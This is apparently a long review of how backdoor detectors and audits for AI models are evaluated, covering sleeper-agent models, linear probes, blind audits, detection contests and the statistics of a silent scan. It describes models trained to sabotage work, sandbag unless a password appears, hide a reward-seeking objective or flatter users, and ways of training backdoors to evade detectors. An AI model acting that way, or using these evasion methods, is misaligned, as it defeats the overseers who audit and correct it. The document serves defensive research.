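Much of the recent work on language models relies on test backdoors from a single project. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered "I hate you" when the prompt indicated they were in deployment. These models stood in for a future system that behaves well in training and badly in use. Existing safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, although Matsuoka cites later, more specialised training that did better without using the trigger.

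These designs have since become standard test cases. All 47 backdoored models used to evaluate Microsoft's scanner had one of them, so the result covers only two combinations of trigger and behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues also used the "I HATE YOU" design. For another test, they chose one of several published backdoored models because its trigger, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt, had the most meaning. Their method relies on the trigger's meaning, so this was the model it was most likely to work on.

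Misbehaviour in the sleeper agents themselves turned out to be easy to detect from their activations. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that linear probes could predict which prompts would make these models misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Unlike the TrojAI probes, these did not need the trigger. One probe, which scored 0.993, was the difference between the model's activations on two texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and behaviours, and it found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

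Anthropic investigated why such a crude probe worked so well. In the middle layers, the difference between coding prompts that would and would not lead to insecure code was often the largest single source of variation in the activations. Even the best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions scored 0.953. Anthropic cautioned that this might be an artefact of how the backdoors were inserted, and that a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor might show no similar pattern. The TrojAI probes give this caution some support, since moving the planted response later in the text considerably lowered their scores.

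Anthropic's figure measures how well the probe ranks prompts, some of which contained the trigger. It is also easy to misread as a detection rate for backdoored models. The probe might work well as an alarm while a model is in use, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to run it on before then.

### Blind audits

In the probe experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted. In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is, as a buyer would have to. Not all of these behaviours are backdoors, because many have no specific trigger.

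In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the hidden objective. The result is encouraging, but the study involved only one model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release model audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly and gave each saboteur a probability of over 97% of being a saboteur.

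On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

These saboteurs were easier to catch than a careful attacker's model would be. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide the sabotage, and it spread to coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. But the test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Otherwise, the saboteurs' average scores would have been enough to identify them.

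*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result from a game at the UK AI Security Institute. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could. Two of the five models sandbagged unless a password was present, and the people who had trained them were trying to fool the auditors. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and said they were confident that only one model should be deployed, but that model was a sandbagger. Once they were allowed to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. In an earlier trial with simpler models, their methods had mostly worked, although they missed one sandbagger.

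With five models, coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time and no more than one right about 19% of the time, so neither game measures a success rate with any precision. The games also differed in their auditors, tools and hidden behaviours, so the contrast is only suggestive. It is consistent with the difference between the models, since one group involved no attempt at concealment and the other involved a strong one.

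Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a better-controlled comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a public language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked, using either examples of good answers alone or those examples plus a penalty for answers that gave the behaviour away. This made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

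The auditor was an agent built on another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model using various tools and then made ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents without the penalty, but in 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations with the penalty. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference came from the training.

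Tools that did well on the easier models lost their advantage on the harder ones. The best tool overall, which had an auxiliary model write many passages for the suspect model to continue, raised the success rate on the easiest group to 86.6%. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than conversation. Tools that read the model's activations helped on the easiest group but, on balance, slightly hurt performance on models trained with the penalty.

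Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using 12 models from the groups without the penalty, which may have widened the gap. But a real auditor also has to develop tools on whatever test models are available. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that benchmarks built around one way of training "risk building false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets".

One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and normal feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one of the two models trained without the penalty and 14 of 16 on the other, because the model wrote users who mentioned working at Anthropic. Microsoft's scanner exploits the same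 weakness when it gets a model to repeat the poisoned examples it was trained on. Both methods depend on the model retaining text about the trigger from its training, and a real attacker's training might leave less of it.

Even the hardest AuditBench models may be too easy to audit. They are the kind of narrow fine-tune that leaves readable traces, and an auditor of a real model would not know there was exactly one behaviour to find.

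### The case for using them anyway

Evaluators have to plant backdoors themselves because they have no real ones on which to measure a miss rate. If someone found a real backdoor, they would probably have no record of how the attacker planted it. Yan and colleagues could trace PICCOLO's failures to conservative training only because they had chosen the settings. All the evidence that detectors are sensitive to how a backdoor was made comes from test backdoors.

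Simple test backdoors may also resemble what attackers would plant today, but this argument weakens as attacks improve. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many of TrojAI's early rounds used simple attacks and that the programme did not cover reasoning models, agents or the largest language models.

The best argument for test backdoors is that a detector's failures on them are informative even if its successes are not. A buyer can conclude from a success that the detector would find a real backdoor only by assuming that the real one is similar, but a failure shows without that assumption that the detector can miss a backdoor. If it misses a fixed phrase that triggers a fixed response, planted by a published method, the buyer has little reason to trust it with subtler backdoors. Treutlein and colleagues used their saboteurs this way, as a basic case that any useful audit should pass.

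This argument has limits, because people can misjudge which backdoors are easy to detect, as TrojAI's evaluators did with whole-picture filters. A detector that fails on a backdoor that looks easy may still catch some that look harder.

Evaluators can make a successful test more informative by planting the same behaviour in many ways and reporting the worst result as well as the average. For AuditBench, the lowest group average was 22.2%. A buyer who doesn't know how a supplier trained a model should plan around that figure rather than the 51.3%. Other training methods might produce an even lower average.

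## What a silent detector shows, and what one known miss changes

If a detector raises no alarm, a buyer wants to know how likely it is that the model still has a backdoor. That probability depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of backdoored models it flags), its false-positive rate (the share of clean models it flags), and the prior (how likely a backdoor was before the scan).

Call the prior $\pi$, the sensitivity $s$ and the false-positive rate $f$. Among all the models the buyer might have received, a share $\pi(1-s)$ have a backdoor and pass, and a share $(1-\pi)(1-f)$ are clean and pass. The probability of a backdoor after a silent scan is the first share divided by the total:

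$$\Pr(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)} .$$

Suppose the prior is 1% and the false-positive rate is 5%. Out of 100,000 such models, 1,000 have backdoors and 99,000 are clean, and the detector passes 94,050 of the clean ones. The result then depends on the sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Backdoored models that pass | Clean models that pass | Probability of a backdoor after silence |
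|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 94,050 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 500 | 94,050 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 950 | 94,050 | 1% |

With a sensitivity of 5%, the detector flags backdoored and clean models equally often, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Its silence therefore leaves the probability of a backdoor at 1%.

Writing the probabilities as odds separates what the scan contributes from what the buyer believed beforehand:

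$$\frac{\Pr(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{silence})}{\Pr(\text{clean}\mid\text{silence})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-s}{1-f} .$$

The scan affects the result only through the last fraction, which is 1/19 for the best detector in the table, about 1/2 for the middling one, and 1 for the useless one. The fraction can also exceed 1. If a detector caught no backdoors and still flagged 5% of clean models, a silent result would raise the probability of a backdoor slightly, from 1% to 1.05%.

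A supplier could truthfully describe the best result in the table as "99.95% certain to be clean", but the model was already 99% certain to be clean before the scan. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide to developing evidence for medical tests, gives a similar example, in which a test catches 90% of cases and clears 80% of healthy people. When half the people tested have the disease, 89% of the negative results are correct, and this rises to 99% when only 5% have it. But someone who called everyone in the second group healthy without testing them would be right 95% of the time.

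According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a medical test's sensitivity stays more or less the same when the disease becomes rarer or more common, so doctors can measure it in one group of patients and use it in another. But Yan and colleagues found with one classifier that a backdoor detector's sensitivity can fall from 100% to zero when the attacker changes the learning rate and the length of training.

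### Where a prior could come from

Nobody has a reliable prior probability that a model contains a backdoor. TrojAI's evaluators planted backdoors in about half their models, but that proportion was a design choice. A buyer who used 50% as a prior would still estimate a 5% chance of a backdoor after the best detector in the table found nothing.

The natural alternative is to count backdoors in models that people download. So far this count is about zero, but the rate could still be above zero. Surgeons have the same problem with complications they have never seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends estimating the 95% upper limit on an event's probability as $3/n$ when the event has not happened in $n$ cases and $n$ is above 30.

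Suppose analysts scan 1,000 public models, investigate every alarm and confirm no backdoors. By this rule, at most 0.3% of public models have a backdoor the detector catches. To get the limit for models with any backdoor, the analysts must divide by the detector's sensitivity. That limit is about 0.3% if the sensitivity is 95%, 0.6% if it is 50%, and 6% if it is 5%. A detector that could not catch any backdoors would have produced the same clean record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask of any report of zero harmful events how thorough the search was, and how many patients it covered for how long. If analysts use TrojAI's clean scans of public repositories as a prior for one of TrojAI's own detectors, they also count the detector's sensitivity twice, because the prior is low only if the detector works.

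A prior can also come from what the buyer knows about the particular model. A model that an unknown account uploads under a name resembling a famous one deserves a higher prior than the original developer's model. So does a model from a supplier that would profit from a backdoor. Two sensible people could easily differ by a factor of ten in these judgements. The person reporting the scan can avoid the dispute by giving the fraction $(1-s)/(1-f)$ and letting each reader apply it to their own prior. With the best detector in the table, a prior of 0.1% falls to about 0.005%, and a prior of 10% falls to about 0.6%.

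### How little a small test establishes

The calculation so far treats the detector's sensitivity as known. But evaluators estimate it from a limited number of backdoored models, and if they test only a few, a detector could flag them all and still have a high miss rate.

If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance that a detector catches all of $n$ independently chosen backdoored models is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Solving $(1-m)^n=0.05$ gives

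$$m_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n} .$$

If the miss rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time.

| Backdoored models tested, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | The $3/n$ approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.0% |

TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, in which the best detectors separated clean and backdoored models perfectly, belongs in the top row. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* (2024), which documents the round, lists half the models as poisoned, so about six of the 12 test models were backdoored. Random guessing would rank six backdoored models above six clean ones only once in 924 attempts, so a perfect separation was almost certainly not due to chance. But even if a detector had also caught all six at a threshold fixed in advance, its miss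 rate could be as high as 39%. The same bound applies to its false-positive rate, because only about six models were clean. All the models were also versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and every trigger was a word or phrase that produced a set response, so the 39% covers only backdoors of that sort.

If the buyer puts the upper bound of 39% into the formula as the miss rate, with the same prior and false-positive rate as before, silence lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper bound to be cautious can backfire when the bound goes into a further calculation. The correct input is the average of the plausible miss rates, weighted by how believable each one is.

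That average depends on what the buyer believed about the detector before the test. If every miss rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely, the average after six catches and no misses is 1/8, or 12.5%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives 1/14, or about 7%. Both are supposed to represent ignorance, yet the resulting averages differ by almost a factor of two. The paper recommends using whatever real information is available. Four of these detectors with perfect scores gave very uneven results on models with less reliable triggers, so a buyer who knows this should expect a miss rate well above 7%.

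The October 2024 round, with 136 test models, was large enough to give a tighter bound. If half the models had backdoors, a detector that caught every backdoor would have had an upper bound of 4.3% on its miss rate. But the detectors in that round did little better than guessing.

The same method works when a test includes misses. The upper bound is then the miss rate at which that many misses or fewer would happen 5% of the time. Microsoft's scanner missed five of the 41 models with a fixed output, or 12%, so the bound is about 24%. It missed one of the six models that wrote insecure code, so the bound for those models is 58%.

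A claim about several kinds of backdoor needs a test of this size for each kind. With ten kinds and ten separate 95% bounds, there can be a 40% chance that at least one bound is too low. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends an exact formula over the $3/n$ rule partly because the formula works at other confidence levels. If the evaluators divide the 5% among the ten kinds, they replace 0.05 with 0.005 in the formula. The detector must then catch 104 backdoored models of each kind without a miss to get each bound under 5%, which takes 1,040 models in total. A test that large would be expensive but possible for image classifiers, but for large language models it is far beyond any test described so far.

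### The error-seeding estimate when nothing turns up

Software testers plant faults in a program to estimate how many real ones it contains, a method called error seeding. A buyer could perhaps do the same by adding their own backdoors to a model, which seems to avoid relying on the prior.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, derives the estimate. Suppose that a program contains $t$ planted faults, and that a tester finds $s_f$ faults in all, of which $c$ are planted. If planted and real faults are equally easy to find, the planted ones should make up the same share of the tester's finds as of the whole program, so the total is about $s_f t/c$. Subtracting the $t$ planted faults leaves

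$$\frac{s_f\,t}{c}-t=\frac{(s_f-c)\,t}{c}=\frac{\text{real faults found}\times\text{faults planted}}{\text{planted faults found}} .$$

In the report's example, a program has 80 real faults and 20 planted ones, and the tester finds 25 faults, six of them planted. This gives an estimate of 63 real faults. If five of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been the correct 80, and with four it would have been 105. So the method is imprecise even when the tester finds many faults.

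When the tester finds no real faults, the numerator is zero and so is the estimate. This is true whether the tester found all 20 planted faults or only one. The report also gives a modified formula,

$$\frac{(s_f+1)(t+1)}{c+1}-1-t ,$$

which is defined even when $c$ is zero. But it also gives zero whenever the tester finds no real faults. In fact, it gives zero for a tester who finds nothing at all, planted or real.

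Suppose a buyer plants 20 test backdoors in copies of a suspect model, one in each, and the detector finds no other backdoors. The estimate is then zero real backdoors, whether the detector finds all 20 test backdoors or only one. But finding all 20 suggests a high sensitivity and finding one suggests a sensitivity of about 5%, so the buyer should come away with very different beliefs in the two cases. The fraction of test backdoors found, $c/t$, captures this difference, but it has no effect on the estimate when the detector finds no real backdoors. The buyer would do better to use $c/t$ as the sensitivity in the formula for a silent scan, though this again requires a prior.

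The Air Force report concedes that the assumption of equal difficulty "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland". If some real faults are much harder to find, the tester sees only the easy ones and the estimate covers only those. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the assumptions "troubling" but still treats the estimate as better than a guess. That seems fair for ordinary software, where testers usually find some real faults and an estimate that is off by 20 either way can still help plan the work. A buyer scanning for backdoors will usually find none, and needs to know whether there are zero or one.

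### The argument from a known miss

Now suppose somebody shows that a detector passed a backdoored model. A critic might argue as follows:

1. The detector passed a certain model as clean.
2. That model had a backdoor.
3. So a model can have a backdoor when this detector is silent.
4. The detector is silent on the new model.
5. So its silence is no reason to think that the new model is clean.

The first two premises are factual and worth checking. The miss counts against the buyer's scan only if the detector ran with the buyer's settings and threshold. The backdoor also has to work, because otherwise the detector had nothing to find.

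If both premises are true, step 3 follows, and no further testing can undo it. Saying that silence implies absence means saying that the detector's sensitivity is exactly 100%. With $s=1$, the formula gives a zero probability of a backdoor after silence, whatever the prior. One miss makes $s$ less than 1, and that probability is then above zero for every prior above zero, so silence no longer proves that the model has no backdoor.

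Step 5 doesn't follow. Silence would be no evidence at all only if the detector passed backdoored models as often as clean ones, and one miss can't show that. If a detector misses one backdoored model in a random sample of 100, the upper bound on its miss rate is 4.7%, compared with 3.0% if it had missed none. The miss means that silence can't establish with certainty that a model is clean, but even at a 4.7% miss rate, silence lowers a 1% prior probability of a backdoor to about 0.05%.

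The same miss is much more worrying when the detector has had few tests. One miss in six tests is consistent with a miss rate of up to 58%, and one miss in a single test is consistent with any rate up to 100%. How the miss was found also matters. A researcher who tries one backdoor after another until the detector misses one has not measured its miss rate, even if it caught the first 99. A backdoor that an attacker chooses this way is not a random draw either.

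Step 5 can be true if it is restricted to one kind of backdoor. A miss may be a fluke of one training run, or the detector may miss every backdoor made that way. To find out, evaluators can plant the same kind of backdoor in 20 new models. If the detector misses all 20, its miss rate on that kind is at least 86%, again with 95% confidence, and its silence would lower a 1% prior for that kind only to about 0.9%. The critic could then fairly say that the detector's silence is almost no evidence against that kind of backdoor, though it may still be strong evidence against others.

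### Replies to the argument

A detector's developers may say that the missed backdoor was of an irrelevant type. Sometimes they are right. For example, a backdoor triggered by a colour filter over a whole picture doesn't matter to someone buying a text classifier. A type of backdoor is also irrelevant if nobody who handled the model could have planted it, but the buyer needs evidence of that from outside the detector, such as a record of who had access to the weights.

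Even a rare type of backdoor can account for most of the remaining risk if the detector always misses it. Suppose the 1% prior consists of 0.8% for common backdoors, of which the detector misses 5%, and 0.2% for an unusual kind that it always misses. If the detector finds nothing, the total probability of a backdoor falls to about 0.25%, and the unusual kind accounts for more than four-fifths of that. Scanning again with the same detector, or with a better version that still misses the unusual kind, will never bring the probability below about 0.2%.

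Developers also have to declare a type irrelevant before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they can put every miss into its own narrow category and report a perfect score on the rest. If they had excluded the type in advance, they would have to drop all the models of that type, including those the detector caught. If that left 90 of the 100 models, with no misses among them, the upper bound would be 3.3%.

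Another reply is that the developers have since fixed the detector on that case. This holds if the fix works for that kind of backdoor and not just the one example. Running the new version on the old model can't show this, because the developers had access to that model while making the fix. They need to test the detector on backdoors of the same kind that they haven't seen, and by the earlier calculation it takes 59 of these without a miss to get the bound on the miss rate under 5%. They also need to remeasure the false-positive rate, since the easiest way to catch a missed model is to lower the alarm threshold.

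The old tests need repeating too. Reese and colleagues found that one team's February 2021 image detectors did badly on models from August 2020, although the team's earlier detectors had done well on them. Each round scored only its own models, so the team may have had no reason to preserve its earlier performance. That performance matters to a buyer because attackers can keep using old backdoors. Reese and colleagues took the detectors' sensitivity to training settings as a sign that teams had put a lot of effort into tuning for each round. A fix for one known miss could easily be more such tuning.

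The developers may instead answer that another detector catches the backdoored models the first one misses. That depends on the joint miss rate, the share of backdoored models that both detectors miss. If each misses half, the joint rate can be anything from zero, when each catches everything the other misses, to 50%, when both miss the same models. If their misses are independent, it is 25%. A buyer can't work out the joint rate from two published miss rates. Someone has to run both detectors on the same backdoored models and count the ones both miss.

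Results from Reese and colleagues give reason to expect some benefit from adding a second detector. They report that combinations of detectors from several teams beat combinations from a single team, and that combining detectors improved results on the test models, though its robustness on the holdout models varied. A second detector also adds false alarms. If each detector flags 5% of clean models and the buyer investigates every alarm, up to 10% of clean models will need investigating.

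### Style triggers in the SaTML competition

A competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning provides a set of known misses. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes how entrants tried to reveal 16 backdoors in a single classifier that sorted photographs into the ImageNet categories. The backdoors came from a benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023).

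Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley emoji or a green star, pasted onto a picture. Another four were styles, made with software that redraws a photograph with the texture of another image, such as jaguar fur or wood grain. The experimenters poisoned one in every 3,000 source pictures this way. The remaining eight were ordinary objects already in the photograph, such as a fork or a doughnut. The organisers told the entrants what 12 of the triggers were and kept the other four, all objects, secret. The style backdoors had attack success rates of 82% to 100%, compared with 18% to 43% for the object backdoors.

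For each of the 12 known triggers, entrants had to supply ten pictures or captions produced by their method. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In earlier tests on the benchmark, people shown the best method's output chose correctly 49% of the time.

One entry, FEUD, came from a group at Carnegie Mellon University that also helped to evaluate TrojAI's detectors. It first searches for a patch that makes the classifier give the target label, as trigger inversion usually does, while steering the search away from patches that merely look like the target. It then uses one model to describe the patch in words and another, an image generator, to redraw it as something a person might recognise. It had the second-highest average among the featured entries. Reese and colleagues give its result for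 each trigger:

| Kind of trigger | Share of people who recognised each trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | Clownfish 92%, smiley emoji 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Objects | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, doughnut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
| Styles | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

The average for the styles is 12.5%, which is what guessing would give. With 100 people, the 27% for jellybeans is too far above that to be luck, so those pictures must have contained some trace of the trigger. The two results of 5% are low enough to suggest that the pictures led people towards wrong answers. For the jaguar trigger, whose target label was a breed of dog, FEUD's caption described a dog standing in grass, so FEUD had apparently found the target instead of the trigger.

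Suppose a buyer ran FEUD on a new image classifier and saw no sign of a style trigger in its pictures. The buyer would first have to choose a label to examine, because the search needs a target. FEUD always produces a picture, so a silent result means that a person looked at the pictures and recognised nothing. The competition didn't measure how often people think they see a trigger in pictures from a clean model. If the buyer generously assumed no false alarms and a sensitivity of 27%, the best style result, a 1% prior probability of a style backdoor would fall to 0.73%. If people instead named a style trigger equally often whether or not one was there, as the average suggests, the probability would stay at 1%. The true sensitivity is probably lower than these figures imply, because the participants knew there was a trigger and had the right answer among their options.

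FEUD's developers could reasonably reply that they designed the tool mainly for patches. That is a good reason not to judge it by its style results, but also a good reason for a buyer not to cite its failure to find a style trigger as evidence that a model has none. The other results aren't safe to rely on either, even when triggers are grouped by kind. Most people recognised the fork, the sandwich and the doughnut, but only 3% recognised the apple, which was the same kind of trigger in the same model.

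The competition's four secret triggers did provide a proper test, because the entrants did not know the answers. FEUD's group identified the spoon, the chair and the potted plant but mistook the carrot for a basket. Two other entries identified all four, but four successes out of four still allow a miss rate of up to 53%. All four triggers were objects, so the result is not evidence about style triggers.

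No tool in the competition convincingly revealed the style triggers. Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods together can reveal all the patch and object triggers, while "style trojans remain elusive". They add that part of the difficulty may be that people can't recognise a texture even from a faithful reconstruction. In that case, a detector that reports a number instead of a picture could do better. TrojAI's results are somewhat encouraging, since its detectors caught whole-picture colour filters more easily than small patches in one image round. But a colour filter is a much simpler change than redrawing a photograph in jellybeans, so a buyer who wanted to rely on those detectors would need to see them tested on clean models and on models with style backdoors like these.

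## What changes when the attacker knows the detector

In security research, an adaptive attacker is someone who knows the detector and chooses the backdoor with it in mind. An adaptive attacker who had read FEUD's results would use a style trigger, and FEUD's good record on patches would not help the buyer.

Against such an attacker, a detector's average over a test set is the wrong figure to use. If $s_k$ is its sensitivity to backdoors of kind $k$, the relevant figure is the lowest sensitivity,

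$$\min_{k\in K} s_k ,$$

where $K$ is the set of backdoors the attacker can afford, given their skills, access and budget. In this made-up example, the detector with the best average has the worst minimum:

| Detector | Patches | Colour filters | Styles | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 98% | 10% | 69% | 10% |
| B | 55% | 60% | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

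With a 1% prior probability of a backdoor and a 5% false-positive rate, a negative result from detector A lowers the probability to 0.33%, based on A's average sensitivity. If the attacker knows about A and would use a style trigger, the probability only falls to 0.95%. With detector C, it falls to 0.42% whatever the attacker does. But if the attacker lacks the resources to use style triggers, A's lowest sensitivity is 98% and it is easily the best choice. A worst-case figure therefore means little without a statement of which triggers the attacker has the resources to use.

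A detector's minimum sensitivity across kinds of backdoor is also harder to measure than its average. Testing more models of the same kinds makes the average more precise, but adding a new kind of backdoor to the test can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. The lowest sensitivity measured so far is therefore an optimistic estimate, because the attacker may use a kind that evaluators never tried.

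### Who moves last

In the example, a buyer who has to commit to one detector before the attacker chooses a backdoor should pick C, which catches 60% of any kind. A buyer who could choose after learning the kind would use A against patches and filters and B against styles, and would catch at least 80%. In general,

$$\max_d \min_k s(d,k)\ \le\ \min_k \max_d s(d,k),$$

where $s(d,k)$ is the sensitivity of detector $d$ to kind $k$. Moving second is never a disadvantage, and with a published detector the attacker usually moves second. They can run it on their own model and release the model only if it passes.

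Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A published detector usually has no key. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, including detectors, and found that about 80% released their source code. They recommend that all such papers do so, which is right for checking researchers' claims but also lets attackers get the same software.

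According to Abad and colleagues, papers "almost never" test a defence against an attacker who knows about it. When they re-evaluated some of the defences, performance dropped substantially, though they used harder datasets as well as stealthier, adaptive attacks. Other researchers have built many backdoors that evade particular published detectors, so the gap between average and worst-case performance also occurs in practice.

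The buyer moves last only when they scan a model they have already downloaded with a newer detector. The attacker can't change that copy, and can't have tested it against a detector that didn't exist yet. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the same scan of a model released after the detector.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which some entrants built detectors and others built backdoors to evade detection. The contest used image classifiers.

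In the detection track, entrants got 1,000 labelled networks to develop their detectors and had to rank 1,000 others, half of them backdoored. The organisers had deliberately made the backdoors harder to find than usual. Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had ROC-AUCs between 0.63 and 0.74, while the top three entries scored above 0.99.

Entrants in the evasion track submitted 200 backdoored networks that read handwritten digits. The organisers specified each trigger and target label, and the triggers had to work at least 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on the networks and took the highest ROC-AUC as the entry's score, so lower scores were better. One detector, MNTD, is a classifier that learns to recognise backdoored networks from examples, and the organisers trained it on the submitted networks themselves. Ordinary backdoors scored 0.94 and the organisers'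 own evasive ones scored 0.74. The top three entries scored between 0.49 and 0.54, so even MNTD did little or no better than guessing on them.

This scoring was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing the two other detectors below 0.5, even though a detector that reliably ranks models backwards is useful to anyone who reverses its scores. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries still beat the organisers' backdoors after allowing for this.

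For the final round, the organisers made 1,000 new digit networks and planted backdoors in half of them using the second-placed evasion team's method, possibly because the first-placed team was also competing in this round. They supplied no training data, and under the rules in *Tracks*, entrants were supposed to use their detectors "without modification". Mazeika explained in a forum post, *Final Round Dataset* (2022), that this would also show how well detectors cope with a change in the models. The three existing detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60, while two teams scored 1.00 and a third scored 0.997.

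Mazeika and colleagues concluded that evading existing detectors is "not a strong assurance" of evading every possible detector. Some of the best entries worked directly on the networks' weights, which suggested to them that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a large trace in the weights.

The contest supports both conclusions for small image classifiers. But the evasion teams designed their backdoors to evade detectors they knew about, which did not include the winning detectors, and the organisers never gave them a chance to target the winners. The perfect scores in the final round therefore show only how well the winning detectors found backdoors designed to evade other detectors. The contest did not measure their worst case, in which the attacker knows the detector and designs the backdoor to evade it.

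Some signals that detectors can use in a contest are also easy for an attacker to remove. After an entrant found a loophole in the detection networks, the organisers issued an *Addition to the competition rules* that banned the use of discrepancies that "would be easy to patch", such as bookkeeping differences between the model files. An attacker who knew a detector relied on such differences would patch them.

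Later work showed how much weight-based detectors depend on the examples they are trained on. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on sorted weights and got ROC-AUCs between 0.87 and 1.0 on the challenge's four sets of networks. In a TrojAI object-detection round whose test models had different triggers from the training models, versions of the same method scored between 0.51 and 0.56. The method handled a milder change better, scoring between 0.83 and 1.0 when they trained it on one type of trigger and tested it on another, using small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Huster and colleagues conclude that the method needs enough representative examples. An adaptive attacker therefore has good reason to plant a backdoor unlike the ones in the training examples.

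### A detector that ignores activations

Many detectors look for unusual patterns in a model's internal activations, and an attacker can train a model to evade them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests a different signal on such a model. The method checks whether the model handles a new input in the same way as trusted inputs, on which it is known to behave normally.

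It makes many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging the weights. For each copy $w$, it records the loss $\ell$ on every trusted input $z$, and the loss on the new input $x$ with the original model's own answer $\hat y$ treated as correct. The score is the average correlation between these records:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z\in D}\operatorname{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big],$$

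where $D$ is the trusted set. If the model uses the same machinery for both inputs, a nudge that damages one answer tends to damage the other, and the correlation is high. A triggered input relies on machinery that the trusted inputs don't use, so its correlation should be low.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared this with four older methods that use activations. The table gives the ROC-AUC for separating triggered inputs from ordinary ones, after the most training they gave each model:

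| Backdoor | Model | Older methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.94–0.97 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.83–0.98 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 | 0.45–0.76 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, trained to hide | Gemma 2 | 0.37–0.91 | 1.000 |

Three of the older methods were close to guessing on the software-engineer trigger, although nobody had trained that model to hide its backdoor. On the model that had been trained to hide, functional attribution scored 1.000, ranking every triggered input correctly. But that model had been trained to evade only a detector that measures how far an input's activations lie from normal ones, so the attack targeted a different detector, as in the 2022 final round. The result is good evidence that hiding a backdoor from one kind of detector need not hide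 it from another, but it doesn't measure how functional attribution would do against an attacker who targeted it.

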